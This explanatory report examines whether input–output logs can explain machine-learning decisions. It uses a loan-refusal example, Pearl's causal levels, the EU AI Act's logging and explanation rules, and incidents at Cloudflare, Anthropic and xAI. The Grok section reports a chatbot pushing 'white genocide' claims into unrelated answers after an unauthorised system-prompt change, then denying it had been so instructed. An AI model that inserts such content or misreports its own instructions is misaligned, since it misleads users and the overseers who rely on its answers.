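# Whether input–output logs can explain the behaviour of machine-learning systems

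## What is the difference between tracing a decision and explaining it?

An input–output log records what went into a computer system and what came out, usually with the time and the system's version. For systems that learn from data, it often also includes a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. Organisations keep such logs to find faults, settle complaints and satisfy auditors. The European Union's AI Act will require them for many high-risk systems from December 2027, after a postponement described in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026). People who consult a log want to know what the system did and, very often, why.

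Take a bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans. Someone applies, the model's output is a refusal, and the bank's server writes one line:

`2026-03-03 14:07 | model 4.2 | income 31,000; debts 12,000; years in job 2; missed payments 1 | output: refuse | score 0.91`

This line records which figures the model received, what it returned, when, and which version was running. If the applicant actually earns 41,000 euros, anyone who checks the line can see that the model received the wrong income. But the line does not show why these figures led to a refusal. The reason may have been the debts, the missed payment, the short time in the job, or some combination. The line also does not show whether the applicant could have changed the result, for example by paying off 2,000 euros or waiting a year. The 0.91 does not explain the refusal either, because it only measures confidence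 in it.

### Rules that nobody wrote

With ordinary software it is easier to get from what the program did to why it did it, because somebody wrote the rule down. If the bank's program contained the instruction "refuse anyone who owes more than 10,000 euros", a reader could follow the figures from the log through the source code and find the reason. Programmers routinely add statements to their code that record the current stage and any error message. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes how they then use those records to work back to the original fault.

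An outage in November 2025 shows how far engineers can trace a software failure. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began returning error pages in place of its customers' sites. The company's account of the incident (Cloudflare, 2025) includes the error line from its servers and the code that produced it. The code had room for 200 entries from a configuration file, and the file had outgrown that limit. The file came from a database query, which had started to return duplicate rows after a change to access permissions that morning. A person had written each of these steps, and another person could read it. Even so, the engineers needed about three hours to stop the bad files. Good and bad versions of the file were alternating, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and they suspected an attack.

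A learned model has no such text at its centre. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe the usual procedure, with loans among their examples. The bank gathers $n$ past cases, each one a pair: an applicant's data $x_i$ and what happened afterwards, $y_i$ (the applicant repaid or defaulted). Its engineers choose a family of possible rules, $\mathcal{H}$, and a loss function $\ell$, which puts a number on how far a prediction is from the truth. A program then searches the family for the rule $h$ with the smallest average loss on the past cases:

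$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

People choose the cases, the family and the loss. The search picks the rule.

In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's language models, the rule is a set of weights, sometimes billions of numbers, that multiply and combine the input figures to produce the output. Training adjusts the weights gradually in the direction that lowers the loss. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that researchers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that a model learns as inscrutable even to its developers. The source code for running such a model consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and the same code with different weights would run a model that approved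 everybody.

In early commercial AI, people wrote knowledge into expert systems as symbols. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) note in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that this produced a chain of reasoning a person could follow. But whether a person can follow a model depends as much on its size as on whether it was learned. A linear regression with four inputs is also learned, and a reasonably skilled reader can make sense of its four weights. If the bank's model were like that, the log line and the model file together would come close to an explanation. The log line alone would not, because it doesn't contain the weights.

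### Traceability and explainability

Traceability is the ability to use records to find which steps, data and system version led to an output. Explainability is the ability to say why a system produced this output and not another, in terms a person can use and test. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) distinguish traceability, which concerns whether somebody can reconstruct how a system used its data, from explainability, which concerns whether somebody can interpret its decisions.

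European policy has paired traceability with explainability since 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent experts appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. *Recital 27*, in the AI Act's preamble, takes up the guidelines and describes transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability". The experts asked for documentation of the datasets, how people gathered and labelled the data, the algorithms, and the decisions themselves. In the passage reproduced in PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, they expected these records to let people identify why a decision was wrong.

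In a passage quoted on the web page *Explicability*, the experts conceded that for black boxes, meaning systems whose workings nobody can read, an explanation of why a model generated a particular output, and of which input factors contributed, "is not always possible". They said that traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do may be needed instead in those cases.

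The guidelines treat traceability both as a way to find the reasons for a decision and as a fallback when those reasons can't be found. The two roles are compatible because the experts had much more in mind than a single log line. An investigator who has the training data, the labels and the algorithm can look for the reasons, while an applicant who has only the bank's one-line log entry is left with the fallback.

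*Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, separates process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governed a system through its design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which cover one particular decision. A bank could give a complete process-based explanation, including the minutes of the committee that approved the system, without telling an applicant why it refused them.

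People also confuse explanations with justifications. Gyevnar and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Saying that the stop was lawful and safe justifies it, but leaves out the mechanism that turned sensor data into braking. A letter assuring the applicant that the bank lends responsibly is also a justification. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that explanations inferred after a decision may distort its causes. A testable explanation offers some protection because it implies that a certain change to the application would have changed the result, which someone can check.

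### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. He argues that information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question at a higher one.

Questions at the lowest level are about what someone observes. Pearl writes them as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of outcome $y$ among cases where $x$ holds. A log is well suited to answering them. Suppose the bank's log covers 200 applicants, and the model refused 60 of the 100 who owed more than 10,000 euros and 20 of the other 100. The log then shows that refusals were more common among applicants with heavy debts.

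The middle level concerns interventions. An intervention changes one thing in a system or its input while holding the rest fixed, to see what follows. Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(x))$, where "do" means that somebody set $x$ rather than just observed it. What would happen to the refusals if the bank set everyone's debts field to 5,000? They might not change, because the model may ignore debts and refuse everyone with a missed payment. If 60 of the heavy borrowers and 20 of the others had missed one, the counts by debt would be the same. A reader could sort the log by missed payments and suspect this, but answering the question also requires something from outside the log, either an assumption about which inputs the model had or a run of the model with the field changed. Pearl holds that passive observation alone cannot provide the answer, however much data there is.

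The top level consists of counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have happened in a particular past case had one thing been different. A counterfactual is written in symbols as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that $X$ was in fact $x'$ and the outcome was $y'$. For example, if an applicant who owed 12,000 euros was refused a loan, a counterfactual question is whether the same applicant would have got it with debts of 5,000 euros.

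The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) points out that interventions usually concern a population and counterfactuals an individual. The two can give different answers even in a very simple model. Suppose the model refuses anyone who owes more than 10,000 euros and also anyone with a missed payment. It refuses all 100 heavy borrowers, 60 of whom have also missed a payment. If their debts were all set to 5,000 euros, the 40 with no missed payments would get loans. Lowering debts therefore helps in 40% of cases across the group, but that figure doesn't describe any individual borrower, because the change reverses the decision for 40 people and has no effect on the other 60. The applicant in the log line has a missed payment and is one of the 60.

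"Why?" normally belongs at this top level. Pearl puts it there, alongside questions such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) does the same in a recent restatement. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan wants to know what in their own file made the difference, not what matters for the average borrower. Answering that requires knowing what would have happened without it. Civil courts reason in a similar way when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. The imagined model is a problem for this test because it would still refuse the loan without the debts, and also without the missed payment, so neither factor passes on its own. A truthful explanation would tell the applicant that each was enough for a refusal, but the log line doesn't distinguish this case from one in which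 only the missed payment counted.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states that answering a counterfactual requires a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the mechanism. This requirement is hard to meet in medicine because, as Pearl observes, researchers cannot take patients who received a drug and run them again without it. With software, they sometimes can. If the bank kept a copy of version 4.2, it has the mechanism, and someone can run the same application through it with one field changed. The result shows only what the model would have done. If the applicant had really owed 7,000 euros less, they might not have missed the payment either, and the bank has no model of that.

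A language model usually picks its next word partly at random, and an agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and acting on the results) may make many such draws. Mahale therefore follows Pearl in requiring that a comparison keep the case and the random draws the same and change only one thing. Mahale shows why with an artificial chain of four steps, in which one step retrieves information that largely decides the outcome and an earlier step has no connection to the outcome. In a run that ended with an outcome of 1, redrawing the unconnected step and every step after it lowered the expected outcome to 0.5, as much as redrawing the retrieval did. The unconnected step seemed to matter only because the retrieval came later and was redrawn too. When Mahale held the original draws fixed, the unconnected step's effect fell to zero, while the retrieval's stayed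 at 0.5. Because each effect is measured against what actually happened, the records kept limit which effects anyone can estimate afterwards.

### Four things people call the cause

Even if the bank can run its counterfactuals, people who ask for "the cause" of the refusal may be after quite different things.

An engineer will probably look first for a fault in the software around the model. For example, a script may have sent monthly income where the model expected annual income, so the model treated the applicant as it would treat anyone with an income that low. Part of the Cloudflare outage was a fault of this kind. The oversized file listed the traits that a machine-learning model uses to score web requests as human or automated. On the older version of Cloudflare's software, the file caused no error page, but all traffic received a score of zero, so customers who had set up rules to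 block bots would have turned away many human visitors. Cloudflare traced the problem to the file and the query that generated it, and reported no flaw in the model's learned weights.

The applicant more likely means the features of the input that mattered, such as the debts or the missed payment. Researchers look for these features with tools such as feature-importance scores and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced the output. Gyevnar and colleagues caution that different methods can produce very different explanations from the same data.

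A researcher may want to know how the model's weights turned these four figures into a refusal. Research at OpenAI gives an example of what a complete answer might look like. The researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, then searched for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for one behaviour. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found detects the opening mark, registers whether it is single or double, and copies that type to the end. It still works when they remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections. This is strong evidence about one very small skill, and the researchers say that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

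In a discrimination case, the relevant cause may lie in the training, since the complaint is about how the model came to have such a rule. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an example with synthetic data in which a model trained to minimise average error, the usual aim, is right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Training to minimise the error of the worst-off group gives 83% and 82%. A wrong refusal for a minority applicant could therefore result from the choice of training objective, made long before the application arrived. It could also result from particular past cases in the training data. Chen and colleagues save copies of a model during training and use them to score how far each training example pushed the model towards or away from a given prediction.

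All four answers can be true of one refusal. Even after choosing one of them, different methods can identify different causes. On 60 runs of Mahale's four-step chain, an existing rule for finding the point where the outcome became inevitable picked the final tool call every time. Mahale's own measure, designed to find the step whose action accounted for the difference in outcome, picked the retrieval in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible and concludes that anyone who reports a cause has to state which question they were answering.

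## What records does EU law require, and does it promise an explanation?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with records and explanations in separate chapters. Most of the record-keeping rules bind the provider, which is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds its own loan model is both provider and deployer, but one that buys a model is only a deployer and may know little about how it works.

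Both sets of rules concern high-risk systems. Some of these are products or safety parts of products covered by the Act's Annex I. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and the examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring, CV sorting and exam marking. One reason the Commission gives for the law is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone was treated unfairly.

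### Article 12, clause by clause

The main rule on logs is Article 12. Its first paragraph, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The article does not define "event". This is a design requirement, and other articles require the resulting logs to be kept.

The second paragraph requires the logs to provide "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Mahale notes that the Act's rules on documentation and records use the word "traceability" only here and never define it. The logged events must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that could undo its original assessment. They must also support post-market monitoring, in which the provider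 collects data on how the system performs once customers are using it, and help the deployer monitor the system in operation.

Explaining a particular decision is not among these purposes. Mahale followed the cross-references to the articles on risk and monitoring and found that none requires a record of what each component did. Those articles deal with whether the system as a whole presents a risk and how it performs over its lifetime. Suppose the bank's software recorded only error messages, model updates and a daily refusal rate for each age group. The bank could spot a faulty update or a drift towards refusing older applicants, but the log would have no entry for any individual applicant. The bank might still argue that these records served all three purposes. A regulator might disagree, but the paragraph does not expressly require an entry for each decision.

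Only the third paragraph lists minimum contents for logs, and it applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each period of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 12 therefore imposes no general duty to log inputs, outputs, model versions or confidence scores. Even the biometric list covers inputs only where the search found a match, so if a system fails to recognise somebody in the database, the minimum log need not contain that person's image. The bank's log line, with its four input figures, output, version and score, contains more than the Article expressly requires for a credit-scoring system. A provider will probably need some of these items anyway, because it is hard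 to monitor a model's performance without recording its outputs, but the provider chooses which items to log and in how much detail.

### Two unfinished standards

Companies usually look to technical standards for this kind of detail. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements if the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec for a standard on logging. Mahale found that the request specifies this standard in two sentences, which require it to cover all the elements of Article 12 but name no log contents of their own. By September 2026 Mahale had found no reference to any harmonised standard under the Act in the Official Journal.

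The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It dates from May 2026, and national standards bodies could comment on it during the public enquiry, which ran until 20 August. Mahale treats its requirements as unknown because drafts at this stage are not public, but a public preview shows the table of contents, the introduction and some definitions.

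The headings on events to log follow the purposes in Article 12. They cover events that support the analysis of hazardous situations, indicate a potential substantial modification, support post-market monitoring, or help the deployer monitor the system. According to the introduction, this part includes requirements for determining exactly which events to log. Another heading concerns continual reassessment of that choice. The draft thus seems to set out a procedure for choosing events, and the events chosen depend on the system. The headings in a separate part on remote biometric identification match the four minimum contents in Article 12. No heading outside that part mentions inputs, outputs, model versions or confidence scores, though the clauses under them may.

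The introduction also links the general logging requirements to "levels of traceability". The public preview ends before the clause that explains these levels, so it doesn't show whether any of them requires enough detail to reconstruct a single decision.

Part of the answer may be in the other standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, which the European draft lists among the documents whose content forms part of its own requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 was unpublished in May 2026, and the European draft cites it without a date and with the prefix "FprEN", which marks a final draft. Neither document was then a finished basis for compliance, and CEN-CENELEC warns on its cover page that the text may change without notice.

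The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Since such monitoring is one of the purposes of logging under Article 12, the guidance could affect what providers log. It is due only three months before the logging duty starts to apply to Annex III systems.

### Keeping the logs and getting access to them

Article 19, reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, which Mahale points out is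 twenty times the minimum for logs.

That documentation includes a description of how the software components fit together, so an authority could still read how the provider had designed a CV-sorting system years after an employer used it. But the log from the day the system rejected a candidate might be gone after six months. If the candidate first suspected discrimination in the seventh month, the remaining documents would describe the system in general and might contain nothing about that application.

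Providers that are financial institutions, such as banks, must keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, so the retention period for the loan model may be different. Mahale observes that the level of detail in those records was not designed for working out causes.

The duty on providers also covers only logs under their control. An agent may use services run by several companies, in which case no single company has to hold the whole record. Mahale found no mention of agents or orchestration in the Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping. The 2026 amendments add "Agentic AI" to a list of technology codes, but the list is for organisations that apply to assess AI systems and does not affect what anyone must log.

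Article 21 requires a provider to give authorities the logs on a reasoned request, as far as the logs are under its control. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can see the source code only after tests based on those materials have proved insufficient. With a learned model, the code may add little, since the rule is in the weights. The training data could help explain how the model came to have that rule. The logs will help only if the provider chose to record something useful.

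The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality law, request documents through the market surveillance authority. Where necessary, that authority must ask the provider or deployer for them. A body investigating discrimination in lending could therefore request the model's documentation through this process, which an individual applicant cannot use.

Article 73(6) is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing why a system acted as it did. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Retraining the only copy of a faulty model, for instance, could destroy the best evidence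 of what went wrong, while testing a copy would leave that evidence intact. However, the paragraph does not list the records that an investigation needs. If the software never logged its inputs, investigators may have to find them from another source, even if the model has been preserved.

### What Article 86 promises

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of an Annex III system, except the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of the Annex. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and the "main elements" of the decision, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

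If the bank's model only produces a score and a loan officer makes the decision, the bank could explain the model's role by telling the applicant that the officer saw the score and gave it considerable weight. It could explain the main elements of the decision by adding that the officer also thought the debts too high for the applicant's income. Together these statements might satisfy Article 86 without revealing why the model gave that score. Mahale reads the Article this way, as a right that ends where an analysis of the system's internal causes would have to begin. The Article gives the applicant no claim against the company that built the model, which probably knows most about it.

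BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues for a broader reading in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says the explanation has to cover the specific data used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome. BEUC reasons that people have a right to complain about breaches of the Act, but can't use it if they can't recognise a breach. It also asks the Commission to issue guidelines on the Article, warning that the right to explanation could otherwise become a formality.

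Mahale's reading fits the wording better where a person really makes the decision than where the bank simply adopts the model's output. In the latter case, the decision is the model's refusal, and the bank could hardly give its main elements without saying something about what led the model to refuse. But Article 86 will not apply in many such cases. Its third paragraph limits it to situations where other EU law does not already provide the right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one for automated decisions. A commentary published by AlgoSoc therefore describes the Article 86 right as being in the shadow of the GDPR right.

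### The Court of Justice on credit scores

Under the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. According to BEUC, a consumer had sought a small amount of credit for a phone contract, an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable, and the company responsible refused to explain, citing trade secrets among other reasons. The Court required the company to explain the procedure and principles behind the actual result concisely and intelligibly, and in enough detail for her to exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision.

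The Court also accepted that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different outcome, though it did not make this compulsory. It held that a company could not comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

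The bank needs the model as well as the log line to tell an applicant whether different data would have changed the decision. In the earlier example, a missed payment was enough for a refusal, so it would be false to tell the applicant that debts of 5,000 euros would have brought approval.

The ruling thus requires more detail about how a system works than Article 86 does on Mahale's reading. It also placed the duty to explain on the company that calculated the score, whereas Article 86 places it on the organisation that uses the output. BEUC argues that the Court's interpretation should carry over to Article 86, partly because both laws use the word "meaningful" and partly because the Court described the GDPR right as a right to an explanation. The argument is reasonable, but the Court was interpreting only the GDPR. Article 86 specifies what the deployer has to explain, and it doesn't mention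 the logic of the system.

### Did the right arrive before the records?

According to Mahale, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties to create and keep records that could support an explanation apply only from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, passed on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the record-keeping rules, citing the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX, which the amended list of exceptions does not postpone. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page reproduces that list. The privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026)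 gives the same general date and the same new date for Annex III systems.

| Provision | Subject | Application date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 73 and 74 | Incident investigations; access to documentation and data | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 11 and 12 | Technical documentation; logging | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 18, 19, 21 and 26 | Retention; access to logs; deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 |

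For Annex I systems, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028, but Article 86 does not cover those systems.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right during the sixteen months. The amendments also postpone almost all of Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that its loan model is not legally a high-risk system until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to it. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring.

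Article 111(2) poses a bigger problem for Mahale's claim. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the Chapter III date of 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers, such as the bank, and the exemption covers "this Regulation" except for the prohibited practices in Article 5. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts the bank from Article 86 as well as from the logging rules for the whole period that concerns Mahale, because any system it uses in that period will have been in use before the Chapter III date.

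The explanatory recital supports a narrower reading, because it describes the exemption as a way to give providers enough time and let them keep selling existing models of a system without further requirements or certification. A court might conclude that the exemption does not remove an individual's right against a deployer. In that case, the mismatch would last longer than Mahale calculates. A loan model that entered service in 2026 and never changed significantly could stay outside the logging rules after December 2027, even though applicants would have a right to an explanation of decisions based on it. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but the exemption for private banks has no end date.

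Mahale acknowledges not analysing how Article 86 interacts with the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Applicants refused by a fully automated system can already use their right under the GDPR, regardless of how the two interact. The bank must then explain the actual result, even though the AI Act does not yet require it to log anything. If the bank has kept neither the applicant's figures nor the version of the model that processed them, it may be unable to explain the result.

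## What can inputs, outputs, versions and confidence scores establish?

Suppose the bank did keep its log entry from 3 March, which records the time, version 4.2, four figures about the applicant, the output "refuse" and the confidence score 0.91. Each field settles some questions, usually when someone compares it with another record.

A wrong income in the input field is easy to catch, but missing data is harder to spot because many programs fill an empty field with a zero. "Missed payments 0" could therefore mean a clean record or a credit agency that never replied, and only a log that keeps the raw value would distinguish the two. Where the software logs the input also matters. If a faulty script converts the income after the server logs it, the log will contain the correct figure but the model will have received a different one.

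A version field of 4.2 rules out any fault that first appeared in version 4.3, and it identifies which test results and training data to look up, if the bank kept them. But the version number covers only the components the bank chose to include. If the cut-off between approval and refusal is in a separate settings file, the credit department can raise it and the log will still show 4.2.

The output field may not match what the bank did, since a loan officer could have overruled the model. The recorded time lets an investigator line up the decision with other events, such as a software release. If refusals jump within five minutes, somebody probably changed the system. A rise over six months is more likely to come from a change in who applies, though neither pattern proves the cause.

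### Was it the new version or the new applicants?

With many lines, the bank can compare periods and versions. Suppose it replaced version 4.1 with 4.2 on 1 March, and the refusal rate then rose from 32% to 40%. With 1,000 applicants a month, chance would very rarely produce a rise that large. The obvious suspect is the new version. Sorting the same lines by debt gives a different picture:

| Applicant's debts | February, version 4.1 | March, version 4.2 |
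|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 euros | 140 of 700 refused (20%) | 100 of 500 refused (20%) |
| Over 10,000 euros | 180 of 300 refused (60%) | 300 of 500 refused (60%) |
| All | 320 of 1,000 refused (32%) | 400 of 1,000 refused (40%) |

Within each band, the two versions refused the same share of people. If the mix of applicants in March had been the same as in February, version 4.2 would have refused $0.7 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 32\%$ of them, as before. The whole rise comes from the larger share of heavy borrowers. The versions may still differ, because the two bands are coarse and a change in the mix of applicants within one of them could have hidden a difference. Running both versions on the same applications would show whether they do.

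The bank can also ask whether its applicants still resemble the people in the training data. A change of this kind is called drift, and the appliedAI Institute lists drift detection among the uses of a log that records each prediction. Credit analysts often measure drift with the population stability index:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{b} (a_b - e_b)\,\ln\frac{a_b}{e_b}$$

Here $e_b$ is the share of the training data in band $b$ and $a_b$ is the share of recent applicants in it. If 70% of the people in the training data owed up to 10,000 euros and 30% owed more, the index for March is

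$$(0.5-0.7)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + (0.5-0.3)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17$$

By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little change and a value over 0.25 means a large one, so 0.17 is worth investigating. The index does not show why the inputs changed. A rival bank may have stopped lending to people in debt, or a new application form may have started to count mortgages as debts. Drift also does not show that the model is making more mistakes, since its rule may work just as well for the new applicants. The model can also get worse without any visible change in the inputs, for example if interest rates rise and people with moderate debts start to default. The bank would notice this only when it learned who had repaid.

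### Three bugs behind one model name

Logs are most useful when the cause lies in the software around the model, provided they include the right field. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an abridged copy of the company's account, attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the serving stack, the hardware and software that run a model.

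One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). After one request went to the wrong server, the user's next message would probably go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none. A log of only the time, model name, prompt and reply would have shown "Sonnet 4" for every request, whichever server had answered. Recording the server as well would probably have exposed the pattern quickly.

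Another bug was visible in the outputs because it put Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time) that should rarely appear. A simple search of the output field can find such characters, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected ones.

The remaining bug was in how the software chose each token. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks from the most likely ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find them, but a compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. An earlier workaround hid the problem until engineers removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the cause. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before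 and after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the fault there. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page, reports that a bug affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. These dates could have narrowed the search, but no input–output log could have led to the cause by itself.

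Diagnosis took weeks for several reasons. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody connected the two immediately because the company had no clear way to match user reports with recent infrastructure changes. *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a blog post, quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't examine the bad replies they needed to find or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic defends the controls as protection for users, and has promised better tools for investigating complaints rather than freer access to conversations.

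Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes outside the models themselves. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and instructed the model to keep its answers short, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after users resumed long-idle sessions. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. The deletion bug shows again why it matters where logging happens. A log of what users typed would have looked normal, but a log of the full text that reached the model would have lacked the earlier reasoning. Anthropic still took more than a week to find the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

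### The instruction that users could not see

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and another about a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

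The public questions and answers showed that something was wrong, roughly when it had started, and that users had not introduced the subject. The remaining possible sources were the model's weights, the software around it, and the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before every user's message. Asking the chatbot did not help identify the source. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, it replied that nobody had.

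xAI's explanation was the system prompt. In its statement, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company says that at about 3:15 that morning somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's usual review.

A system prompt is part of the model's input. If the log had stored the complete input, an engineer could have compared an entry from before 3:15 with one from after it and read the difference in plain English. That is about as close as a log comes to containing a cause, but it would still leave questions open. VentureBeat points out that xAI did not say who made the change or exactly what it was. xAI's statement also doesn't explain why an instruction about one political topic affected answers about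 baseball, which depends on both the instruction's wording and how the model handles instructions.

After the incident, xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Two months later Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI again blamed the chatbot's instructions. According to the company's account, reproduced in Willison (2025), its engineers ran experiments to identify the lines responsible. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison noticed that this text was missing from the prompt history on GitHub, which xAI updated by hand. Anyone who relied on that history would have investigated the wrong input. Storing the prompt, or a code that identifies its exact text, with each request avoids this problem.

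### Refusals by age, and the loans nobody made

A log can also show that a system treats groups differently. The loan log has no field for age, so the bank would first have to join it to its customer records. Suppose the bank then finds that the model refused 20 of 100 applicants over thirty and 50 of 100 applicants under thirty. Beyond the ages, this comparison needs only the logged decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets this measure aside because anyone can estimate it directly.

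The log does not show where the gap comes from. Younger applicants may have larger debts or less time in their jobs. The model may have learned from past loan decisions in which the bank's staff were harsh on young people. Or the agency that supplies payment histories may have poor data on anyone who has recently left home. Checking whether the gap remains among applicants with similar debts would make some of these explanations less likely, but the bank would still not know how the model came to treat the two groups as it does.

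It is harder to establish whether the refusals were mistakes. If a refusal is right when the applicant would have defaulted, the bank needs to know what would have happened to a loan it never made. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this as the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

Suppose that 8 of the 80 older borrowers whom the model accepted later defaulted, and so did 5 of the 50 younger ones. The default rate is 10% in both groups, which looks fair. But nobody knows how many of the 50 younger people whom the model refused would have defaulted. If 40 would have, most of the refusals were justified, but if only 5 would have, the same rate as among those who got loans, the model turned away 45 people who would have repaid. The log would be the same in both cases. *Bridging Prediction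 and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents both their accuracy and their fairness for applicants as a whole.

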